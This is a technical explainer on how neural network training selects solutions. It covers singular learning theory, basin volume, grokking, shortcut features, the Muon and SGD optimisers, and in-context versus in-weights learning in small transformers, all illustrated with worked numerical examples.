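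The optimiser does not always help, as the experiment with 20% random labels showed. In grokking, too, gradient descent first finds a poor solution. None of these comparisons included randomly sampled networks that fit a modular arithmetic table, so they do not show whether gradient descent initially finds a worse solution than random search would, or whether most solutions that fit the table are equally bad.

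## How much room a trained solution occupies

Researchers can start from one trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its loss rises, instead of sampling all of weight space. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, describes this room mathematically and predicts which solutions Bayesian learning will favour.

### Weights that can move freely

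Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight *a* and an outgoing weight *b*, and the loss is (ab − 4)². Every pair of weights on the curve ab = 4 fits exactly, including (1, 4) and (2, 2). The pairs with a loss below a small tolerance ε form a thin strip along this curve, and the strip's width is proportional to √ε. If the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the strip's area falls by a factor of about 10.

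Now suppose both weights must be exactly 2, with a loss of (a − 2)² + (b − 2)². The low-loss region is then a disc of radius √ε, and its area falls by the full factor of 100. Both models have two weights, but the strip's area shrinks more slowly because the weights can move along the curve without changing the output.

Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum usually follows

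V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

for small ε, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the exponent λ the name in their title. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. If a model has d weights and every one of them matters independently, λ is d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights leave the outputs the same, so λ is usually lower. It can also be lower than a count of the free directions would suggest. With a loss of a²b⁴, for example, λ is ¼ at the point where both weights are zero.

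The local learning coefficient, λ, is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves, so a lower λ means a simpler solution. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how the weights are written. Parameter norm and curvature can change. For example, the weights (1, 4) and (2, 2) have different norms, and the total curvature of the loss is 34 at the first and 16 at the second, but λ is ½ at both.

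### When more data justify more complexity

In Bayesian learning, the posterior probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of training examples. Settings whose loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n therefore have very little probability. The total probability of a basin, the low-loss region around a solution, is roughly e^(−nL) times its volume at a tolerance of 1/n, where L is the loss at the bottom. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the basin's free energy:

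free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

The basin with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The formula uses the natural logarithm and leaves out constants, including c, that can matter when n is small.

Suppose a simple basin has a coefficient of 10 and an extra loss of 0.02, while a complex one has a coefficient of 60 and no extra loss.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple basin | Free energy, complex basin |
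|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 414 |
| 10,000 | 292 | 553 |
| 25,000 | 601 | 608 |
| 50,000 | 1,108 | 649 |

The simple basin is more probable than the complex one until there are about 25,000 examples. The switch is abrupt, and with 500 more examples the complex basin is about 8,000 times as probable as the simple one.

A more complex solution is preferred if each extra unit of λ reduces the loss by more than (log n)/n. That threshold is 0.0069 with 1,000 examples and 0.00012 with 100,000, so more data favors more complex solutions, but only if they fit better. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is preferred at every dataset size, by a margin that grows with log n.

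Between 2,500 and 25,000 examples, Bayesian learning favours the simple basin even though the complex one would predict better. Averaging over the posterior within a basin adds an expected error of about λ/n to the basin's own loss, which gives a total of about 0.02 + 10/n for the simple basin and 60/n for the complex one. The two totals are equal at 2,500 examples, and the complex basin's is lower with more.

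### Estimating the coefficient

Researchers can calculate λ exactly only for simple models. For other networks, Lau and colleagues move the weights around randomly near the solution, using a sampling method that favours low loss and pulls the weights back towards where they started. They then calculate

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

With 10,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54. When Lau and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Most of the networks had almost zero training loss, so training loss alone could not distinguish them.

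Lakkapragada (2025) checked the estimator on models with known learning coefficients in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. For linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the theoretical curve but were around 13% too low. The estimates for polynomials were also too low, which Lakkapragada attributes to the restricted range of inputs creating exact redundancies. But restricting the range cannot do this, because a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients. A likelier reason is that high powers of numbers between -1 and 1 are close to zero, so the sampler can change their coefficients with hardly any effect on the loss. The estimator may therefore fail to distinguish weights that have very little effect from weights that have none.

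### From a pentagon to a hexagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network small enough to compare theory with experiment. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in many of its solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

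The network has 18 numbers, 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, which leaves 17 directions that can affect a hexagon's loss, so λ is 17/2, or 8.5. A pentagon ignores one input, so three numbers, the input's bias and the two weights that make up its arrow, can change slightly without affecting the output. That leaves 14 directions and a λ of 7.

The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and the pentagon 0.06874. The free-energy formula therefore predicts that the posterior favours pentagons when there are few examples and hexagons when there are many. Chen and colleagues found this switch when they sampled from the posterior at different dataset sizes.

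Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD. The loss fell in sudden steps, and the estimated coefficient rose at each one, so training moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. They propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each step. The resemblance supports this idea but does not establish it, because the Bayesian transition happens as the dataset grows, while the steps happen during training on a fixed task.

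### Does complexity fall during grokking?

Grokking should look different because the training loss is already close to zero before the network generalises, leaving little to gain from a better fit. If free energy explains the change, the general solution should have a lower coefficient than the memorising one.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tested this on addition modulo a prime p. They used networks with one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares its total input. These networks were simple enough for them to derive formulas for λ.

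For the general solution, they counted the directions that each neuron adds. A neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling all the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so one direction does not count. If the neurons all contribute independently, then

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Cullen and colleagues assume that in the memorising solution, the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights change. The coefficient then lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

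In their main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024. The formulas give a coefficient between 2,783 and 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, the opposite of the expected order. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer neurons than it has. The general solution could have the lower coefficient if it used fewer than 344 neurons, and would certainly have it with 35 or fewer. However, their estimates of the final coefficient rose in proportion to the network's width, which suggests that wider networks did use more neurons. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula treats the incoming weights as fixed while the generalising formula lets them vary.

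The evidence that complexity falls comes mainly from measurements during training. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply, while training accuracy barely changed. Although the estimates used only training data, they contained information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

The absolute sizes of these estimates mean little. Changing the sampler's settings changed the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude, so Cullen and colleagues kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values. Comparisons between architectures are even riskier. Lakkapragada briefly reports a test on sine waves in which a wide network that memorised had a lower coefficient than a model that generalised, because the wide network had so many redundant weights that its solution looked simple by this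 measure.

### Measuring the volume itself

The coefficient describes how quickly volume shrinks, not how much there is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume directly:

1. Start at the trained weights and choose a random direction.
2. Find how far the weights can move before the network's output probabilities differ from the original ones by more than a set amount.
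3. Repeat for many directions and combine the distances into a volume, giving each region the probability it has under the distribution used to draw the starting weights.

Sampling directions at random works badly in high dimensions, because the volume depends on the distance to the region's edge raised to a power equal to the number of weights. The few directions in which the edge is far away account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often from directions that appear flat. The method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat a larger estimate as a more accurate one.

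For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability that a random draw would land in the trained model's neighbourhood is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is equivalent to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a standard format uses to store one. Either the probability estimate is too low, or the starting distribution is a poor way to encode trained weights.

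Comparing volumes between networks is more useful than looking at the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by also training it to perform poorly on a separate set of images. Both fitted their ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller volume. The volumes differed even when the researchers measured them on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

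However, volume is informative about generalisation only between networks that fit the same data about equally well. Pythia's volume shrank throughout training as the model learned more, so a small volume does not always mean poor generalisation. The poisoned image network had the larger volume until about step 30,000 because the poisoning had slowed its learning.

These measurements also did not show the slow shrinkage that singular learning theory describes. For small tolerances, volume changed as if every weight mattered independently. Scherlis and Belrose suggest two possible reasons. They required the network's output probabilities to stay close to the original, which is stricter than requiring a low loss, and their starting distribution limits how far a free weight can move.

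### Small solutions that generalise

Among networks that fit the same data, the one that generalizes better can occupy less volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of MNIST and measured each solution's volume using the loss on the same 60 training images. Networks trained on only those 60 images reached a test accuracy of about 67.5%. Networks trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%, but they occupied much less volume, and their weights could not move as far before the loss on the 60 images reached 0.1.

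One possible reason is that a network trained on only 60 images can give all of them large margins, so its weights can move a long way before the loss rises. How far they can move is a poor indicator of how well the network classifies digits it wasn't trained on.

The result contradicts the idea that flatter solutions always generalise better, but it fits the volume hypothesis. Good solutions exist even with only 60 examples, but they occupy so little volume that training is unlikely to find them. Adding data shrinks almost all solutions. Those that fail on the new examples shrink fastest or disappear, so a relatively small solution can become the largest one left. On MNIST, each tenfold increase in data reduced the distance the weights could move by about a third.

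Flatness can still help when the data stay the same. Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat regions, led to larger volumes and modestly better test accuracy. Adding mislabelled images led to solutions with much smaller volumes than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most small-volume solutions generalise badly.

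Modular addition was an exception to the pattern in images. When the training set was large, the solution sometimes occupied less volume than one trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins of a similar kind could together fill more space than one large basin. If so, measuring a single basin would miss most of the relevant volume.

They also found that volume shrank steadily during grokking on arithmetic modulo 97, even while test accuracy was flat. Volume and coefficient can move in different directions, so this need not conflict with the falling coefficient that Cullen and colleagues reported. Suppose a memorising solution has volume ε^60 and a general solution has volume 10^(−150) × ε^10.

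| Loss tolerance | Memorising solution | General solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^(−120) | 10^(−170) |
| 0.001 | 10^(−180) | 10^(−180) |
| 0.0001 | 10^(−240) | 10^(−190) |

The general solution has the lower coefficient, but it has the larger volume only when the tolerance is below 0.001. Fan and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 for modular arithmetic.

Cullen and colleagues saw a similar disagreement within their own runs. After accuracy levelled off, the coefficient kept falling while the average curvature of the loss began to rise. Some weights may have become freer to vary while the rest needed more precise values. Nobody has yet compared the coefficient with the volume at several tolerances in the same grokking run, so it is unclear whether this fully explains the disagreement.

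### Favoured is not the same as reached

The free-energy formula ranks solutions by posterior probability, whereas gradient descent follows a path from one starting point. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample from the posterior in real networks. Gradient descent corrects errors along steep directions much faster than along shallow ones, so the final weights are not spread out as they would be under the posterior. Noise of equal strength in every direction would eventually fix this, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions. They find it more plausible that volume governs which basin training ends in, even if it does not govern where the weights settle within that basin.

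Cullen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use the coefficient to identify which solution is statistically preferred, and treat the timing of the switch as a matter of training dynamics.

Lakkapragada proposed that the delay between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two. The proposal is modelled on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which links the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules have to cross. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, only 168 generalised. Among these, the change in free energy was related to the logarithm of the delay but explained little of its variation. The direction of the relationship is also hard to interpret, because the paper's definition of the change conflicts with the sign the paper gives it.

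Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 small networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied. The sign of the slope depended on how the analysis identified the transitions, so Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

Even a clear relationship would not have fully tested the analogy. The Arrhenius law depends on the height of the ridge between two valleys, which the difference in height between the valleys does not determine. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

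Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces the behaviour. Comparing it with the volume around the final weights would directly test whether training reaches the solutions with the most room.

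## Simple features learned first, and when they are the wrong ones

A solution's norm and volume do not depend on when training reaches it. The order of learning can also favour simple solutions, even with no penalty on the weights. The clearest example is a two-layer linear network, because its training equations can be solved exactly.

### One component at a time

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but the second layer changes how the network learns them.

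The relationship between inputs and targets splits into separate components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the targets. A component has a strength, s, which is larger if the link explains more of the variation in the targets. The network has its own strength for each component, σ, which should rise from near zero to s. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out the standard result for gradient descent, which they trace to a 2014 paper by Saxe and others:

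growth rate of σ = 2σ × (s − σ)

The term s − σ is the remaining error. The factor of σ comes from each layer's gradient being proportional to the other layer's weights, so a component with tiny weights grows slowly, like a circuit with small subweights in the lookup-table model. Early in training, σ grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the time to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s.

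Suppose there are three components with strengths 4, 2 and 1, and the network starts with σ = 0.000001 for each. The loss below is half the sum of the squared errors.

| Time | σ for strength 4 | σ for strength 2 | σ for strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 10.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

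The components reach half their final strength at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9, close to the 1:2:4 ratio that the 1/s rule gives.

Between these stages the loss hardly changes, because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss would still fall if the weights moved in certain directions. Suppose the network has learned the first component exactly and has weights of zero for the other two. The first component has no error left to correct. The other two do, but their gradients are multiplied by weights that are zero, so training would stop there permanently. A real network passes close to this point with tiny weights for the second component, and the loss stays flat until those weights have grown exponentially to a size that noticeably reduces it.

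During training, the rank of the network's overall matrix (the number of independent components in it) rises from one to two to three, so stopping early gives a simpler solution. Training to the end gives all three components, so in this example the order in which the network learns them doesn't change the final solution. But if several solutions fit the data equally well, the order can affect which one training finds.

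The equations assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights are vanishingly small and already lined up with the components. Small weights tend to line up early in training anyway. The early solutions are simple in the narrow sense that they contain few components. The network learns the strongest components first, but a component of strength 4 is no simpler than one of strength 1.

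### Muon and the loss of order

Jordan and others introduced the optimiser Muon in 2024, and developers have since used it to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon splits the update to each weight matrix into components and makes all the nonzero ones approximately the same size. Dragutinović and colleagues analysed an idealised version that makes the sizes exactly equal and omits momentum, the usual practice of carrying over part of the previous update.

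In the two-layer linear network, this removes the disadvantage of tiny weights. The weights for every component grow at the same constant speed in both layers. Since σ is the product of the two layers' weights, it equals t² at time t until it reaches s and stops. Components of strength 4, 2 and 1 finish at times 2, 1.4 and 1. (These times are not comparable with those in the table, since the two methods take steps of different sizes.) All three components grow from the start and the weakest finishes first, so the network never passes near the saddle points.

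Equal updates also make the weights overshoot and oscillate once the network has learned a component almost exactly, because any leftover noise in that direction still produces a full-sized step.

Dragutinović and colleagues found the same contrast in a simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Such a layer has several heads that work in parallel. In a simulation with 20 heads and a two-component task, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task needed, whereas equalised updates activated all of them.

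### When learning everything at once hurts

Dragutinović and colleagues built a task with more than one perfect solution to test whether the order in which a network learns features changes what it ends up computing. Their linear network had seven inputs and seven outputs, each with its own layer of weights, connected through a shared hidden layer. Each input used its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, but the correct answer for a number was the same at every output. The network was trained on only two outputs per input, or 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

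The networks trained with SGD and idealised Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave correct answers for the 35 unseen pairs. Its solution used about four independent components in the hidden layer, as many as the task requires. Idealised Muon's solution used considerably more, which Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network memorised each pair.

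They again attribute this to learning speed. A solution that works for many pairs receives gradients from all of them, so gradient descent learns it faster than a solution that works for only one. When the optimiser makes all the updates equal, the shared solution loses this advantage. Here the order of learning does affect the final solution, although neither method used a penalty favouring the shared one.

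In a second test, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. With a step of 3, for example, a sequence might run 1, 4, 7, 2. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on −2. A network trained with SGD predicted the −2 sequences almost as well as those with a step of 2, but networks trained with Muon, Adam or Adam's variant AdamW did poorly. Extra weight decay did not help Muon.

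This advantage of SGD disappeared when the researchers reduced the size of each head, replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added the feedforward layers that most transformers have between attention layers. Most practical language models use cross-entropy, layer normalisation and feedforward layers, so the experiment is weak evidence that Muon harms them.

One follow-up does support the explanation. The researchers trained the transformer with AdamW but let its heads, and the weights within them, start changing only one after another. The network then did better on the unseen step, though the result depended heavily on the learning rate. Presenting the steps in stages during training with Muon did not help. Ordering the weight changes therefore helped more than ordering the data, although the two tests used different optimisers.

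### A digit and a pixel

Learning components in order of strength can help or harm, depending on which is strongest. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by adding one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that identified the digit. An image network could then classify the training images by the digit's shape or by the pixel's position. To see which it used, they tested it on images where the shape and the pixel indicated different digits.

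SGD produced a network that relied mostly on the digit, even after ten times the usual training, while Muon produced one that relied more on the pixel. The last hidden layer of both networks contained information about both features, so the networks differed in how much they relied on each feature rather than in whether they had learned it.

SGD favoured the digit over the added pixel because a handwritten shape covers many pixels and so gives a stronger signal. A preference for short programs would have produced the opposite result, since a rule that reads the position of one pixel takes far less code than a rule that recognises handwriting. The researchers also varied the intensity of the added pixel. SGD reached a higher best accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the intensity was low, but a lower one when it was high.

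Earlier studies reported that Adam and Muon handle misleading features better than SGD. But Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that the best optimiser depends on whether the misleading feature is stronger or weaker than the useful one.

### When the easy feature wins

The added pixel is a shortcut feature, an easily learned property of the input that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) is an influential paper on the harm such features cause. It measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes.

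In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) summarises findings that networks could rely entirely on the simplest feature, which made them more vulnerable to changes in the data. This reliance could also harm generalisation when the simple feature was less predictive than a complex one. Common remedies, such as combining the predictions of several networks, did not reliably help.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism behind one of its theorems. Suppose there are four examples, two labelled 1 and two labelled −1.

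| Label | Simple feature | Complex feature | Label × simple | Label × complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Either feature separates the classes perfectly. The simple feature needs only one threshold, while the complex one needs two because the examples labelled 1 lie between the others. The last two columns show which way each example pushes the feature's weight in a linear model. All four push the simple feature's weight in the same direction, for a total of 4, but their pushes on the complex feature's weight cancel. A nonlinear network can learn the complex feature, but the gradients for that feature are less consistent, so the network learns the simple one faster.

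### Parity with distractions

Paren tested the same conflict using features whose reliability and difficulty could be set exactly. Each feature is a string of bits, and the rule is the parity of a fixed, hidden half of the bits. To learn the rule, a network must find which half matters. There are six possible halves of a four-bit string and 3,432 of a fourteen-bit string, so longer features are harder. Paren made some features less reliable by having them point to the wrong label in a fixed share of examples.

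In the most direct test, each input contained one strong feature that was always right and five weak features that were each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the weak features is right only about 68% of the time, so a network needs the strong feature to do well on new inputs. Paren trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, stacks of fully connected layers) on 8,000 examples.

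Both types of network reached about 99.9% accuracy on their training data. When the weak features had four or six bits, both struggled to use a strong feature of ten bits or more. When the weak features had two bits, the networks failed to use the strong feature only when it had fourteen. Since the weak features could not account for 99.9% accuracy, the networks that missed the strong feature must have memorised many training examples.

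The strong feature was not too hard to learn by itself, since both networks reliably learned a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples in a separate experiment with no weak features. The weak features therefore probably interfered, but they also lengthened the input, which makes memorising easier and gives the network more irrelevant bits to rule out. In another of Paren's experiments, adding bits of pure noise usually had a smaller effect, except when data were scarce.

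With fresh examples at every step, the networks could no longer memorise the training data. The MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse and failed to learn the longer strong features. Even on fresh data with no weak features, the transformers were no better than chance on parities of 12 bits or more after 10,000 steps. Some of their failures must therefore come from slow learning rather than from the presence of an easier feature.

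Paren's other results support this. Transformers trained on 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity reached only 51% accuracy on the training data after 10,000 steps, but 100% on both training and test data after 100,000 steps. A network that seems to prefer a simple solution may therefore just need more training to learn the harder one.

More data did solve the problem in a milder case. Paren combined an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits whose reliability varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both types of network learned to use the better feature in every combination.

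The transformers did better than the MLPs with unreliable features but worse with long ones. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the models differed in more than architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights as MLPs of the same nominal width, and only the transformers used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

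### Shading instead of texture

Parity is an artificial task, and the networks that failed on it mostly lacked the data or the time to succeed. Şirin and colleagues looked for shortcuts in real photographs of fabrics, ground surfaces and tissue samples, where the useful information is in fine texture. They divided each image into frequency components. The low-frequency ones change slowly across the image and include background shading, while the high-frequency ones carry fine detail. (This is a different idea from a network learning slowly varying functions first, which concerns how its output changes as its input changes.)

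Networks trained on these images depended heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies. For ground surfaces, the lowest frequency alone accounted for 28% of the accuracy, measured by how much accuracy fell without it. Şirin and colleagues then removed some low frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy improved by up to 10% on ordinary new images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies.

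Removing the low frequencies cannot make a better rule available, because the original network could have learned to ignore them. The first result is therefore good evidence that training found a worse solution than the network could represent. It also shows that a simple feature can cause harm even when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

The strength of the features may explain this better than their simplicity. Low frequencies contain most of the variation in an image's brightness, so the linear network would learn them first. Şirin and colleagues also rescaled the images after removing the low frequencies, which made the remaining detail stronger. Some of the improvement could have come from the rescaling, and they did not test the two changes separately.

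The benefit varied with the type of image. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, accuracy rose by only 0.6%. On satellite and galaxy images, removing low frequencies reduced ordinary accuracy by about 1% but improved accuracy on altered images by 3% to 7%. On deliberately blurred images, where fine detail is damaged, accuracy could rise or fall.

Large pretrained models also varied. DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, gained up to 1.5% on ordinary images of ground surfaces. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, lost accuracy sharply when the low frequencies were missing. The researchers kept both models' features fixed and trained only a final layer, so CLIP could not learn replacement features.

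### When a complex feature pays for itself

These results raise the question of how much data it takes for a network to abandon a simple feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer it by treating learning as compression. As in Musat's account of weight decay, the message consists of a model that predicts the training labels, followed by corrections for its errors. For N examples,

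total bits = bits for the model + N × average bits per label

The number of bits needed to describe a feature is fixed, while the number needed to encode the labels grows with the amount of data. A complex feature is worth using once it saves more bits on the labels than the extra bits needed to describe it.

Suppose a simple feature predicts a two-class label with 10% error, and a complex feature never errs but takes 180 more bits to describe. A model using the simple feature gives its predictions a probability of 0.9. Each correct prediction then costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and each error costs −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The average is

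0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.469 bits per label

The complex feature needs no bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 180/0.469, or about 384, examples. The table leaves out the bits that both models need.

| Training examples | Simple feature (bits) | Complex feature (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 180 |
| 384 | 180 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 469 | 180 |

If the simple feature had 20% error, the switch would come after about 250 examples. If it had 10% error and the complex feature had 5%, the saving per label would be much smaller, and the switch would come after about 986. This switch point differs from Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, where both circuits fit the training data and memorising becomes less efficient with each new example. Here, the switch happens because the simple feature's errors add up until they outweigh its simplicity.

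More data can also make a network less reliable. If the most accurate feature in training is a complex one that fails elsewhere, a small dataset keeps the network from relying on it, because the gain in accuracy does not yet outweigh the added complexity. Marty and colleagues therefore predict that on some tasks networks use a simple shortcut when data is scarce, the reliable feature at intermediate dataset sizes, and a complex shortcut when data is plentiful.

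### Measuring the cost of a feature

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues measured how many bits a network requires to describe a feature. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative, and measured how well each network predicted the next batch of labels. The description length is the sum, over all labels, of the loss above its final value. For example, if the loss is 0.8 bits per label for the first 100 labels, 0.5 for the next 100, and 0.2 after that, the description length is 100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3 = 90 bits.

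By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Parity is not simple in this sense, even though a short program can compute it. In Paren's test with a fourteen-bit strong feature, specifying which half of the string matters takes only about 12 bits. Using that feature instead of the five weak ones would save about 0.87 bits per label, so a compressor that already had a short code for parity would switch to it after about 14 examples, whereas Paren's networks had not switched after 8,000.

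Marty and colleagues trained small MLPs to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one set-up, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its colour matched the label in 75% of the images. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

In another experiment, shape predicted the correct label 85% of the time. Colour was useless alone, because its meaning was reversed in half the images, but a pattern along the edge of each image showed which meaning applied. To use colour, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. As the amount of training data increased, networks relied more on shape and then less, as those with the largest datasets learned to combine the pattern with the colour. They became more accurate on images like those in training but worse at using shape, which would work elsewhere.

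The researchers then varied the reliability of the features and the number of edge patterns. They compared the dataset size at which the formula predicted each switch with the size at which trained networks changed their main feature, and found a correlation of 0.976. As the formula predicts, the switch happened at a smaller dataset size when the simpler feature was less reliable, and at a larger one when there were more patterns to memorise.

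The networks switched from one feature to the other more gradually than the theory predicts, and they used both near the predicted switching point. The theory allows only models that use one type of feature at a time, so it can't describe such mixtures.

The high correlation is impressive, but the predictions came from the learning curves of similar networks trained on each feature separately. It shows that those curves predict what happens when the features compete, not that training favours short programs. As Marty and colleagues note, a feature's measured complexity also depends on the training method. Networks trained with Muon relied more on the added pixel, which suggests that a different optimiser could change the point at which networks switch features. The tests of these predictions used only AdamW.

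## Small transformers that switch between learning from context and recalling from weights

Small transformers trained on sequences can reverse the order seen in grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later. They first work out answers from examples in the input, which also works on unfamiliar material, and later rely on associations stored in their weights.

### Two ways to label a drawing

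Suppose each input to a transformer contains several handwritten characters, each followed by its numeric label, and ends with one more character, the query, which the transformer has to label. During training, each character always has the same label, and the query's character always appears among the earlier examples. The transformer can therefore either find the matching example and copy its label, which researchers call in-context learning, or recall the label from its weights, which they call in-weights learning.

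Both strategies give the right answer on every training input, so telling them apart takes a different test. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one. If character X always had the label 23 during training and character Y always had 24, the test swaps the two labels and then asks for the label of X.

| Strategy | Answer when X is labelled 23 | Answer when X is labelled 24 |
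|---|---|---|
| Copy from the context | 23 | 24 |
| Recall from the weights | 23 | 23 |

A transformer can copy from the context using two attention heads in successive layers. With the swapped labels, they work as follows:

1. At the position of each label, the first head looks at the item just before it and copies information about that item. The position of the label 24 now carries a record of X.
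2. At the position of the query, the second head looks for a record that matches X. It finds the one at the label 24 and copies that label to the output.

The second head is an induction head. These steps don't depend on the label X had during training, so the same circuit can handle new pairings.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on 1,600 characters, with 20 drawings of each, for up to 50 million steps. To measure in-context learning, they relabelled the characters 0 and 1 at random in each test input, so labels stored in the weights did not help. Accuracy rose above the 50% expected from guessing and later fell back, while the training loss kept falling. Training in an earlier study with the same settings ended at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so the decline did not appear in its results.

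The number of layers had no consistent effect on this decline. Training on more characters made in-context learning stronger and slower to fade.

When Singh and colleagues increased weight decay to 0.0001, in-context learning stopped declining, at least within the length of their runs, and in-weights learning faded instead. With stronger decay, in-context learning faded again, but in-weights learning did not replace it. They conclude that the in-context circuit has the smaller norm.

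They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when the decay covered only the attention layers, but it lasted better when the decay covered only the feedforward layers or only the part that processes the drawings. Earlier work suggests that feedforward layers store much of what a network memorises, so weight decay may preserve in-context learning by making it harder to store memorised information there.

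### Does efficiency explain the switch?

Varma and colleagues conjectured that, with enough data, weight decay should favour induction heads over memorised labels. Induction heads carry out a general rule, so they should need less parameter norm to produce equally large logits.

The direction of the switch fits this conjecture when there is weight decay. Without weight decay, the network moves towards the supposedly less efficient strategy. The absence of a penalty does not fully explain this, because Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards efficient circuits even without one, so some other influence must outweigh that bias.

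The most likely explanation is the loss. Attention usually spreads a little weight over non-matching positions, and two drawings of the same character differ. Singh and colleagues suggest that these imperfect matches give in-context learning a slightly higher cross-entropy than recall, even when all its answers are correct. Weight decay could then reverse the preference for recall. As an invented example, suppose copying has a cross-entropy of 0.02 and a squared norm of 100, while recall has a cross-entropy of 0.001 and a squared norm of 400.

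| Strength of weight decay | Penalised loss, copying | Penalised loss, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.201 |

The model recalls from its weights when weight decay is weak and copies from the context when it is strong. In Varma and colleagues' theory of the critical dataset size, by contrast, the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit the model ends up using, because both can fit the data equally well.

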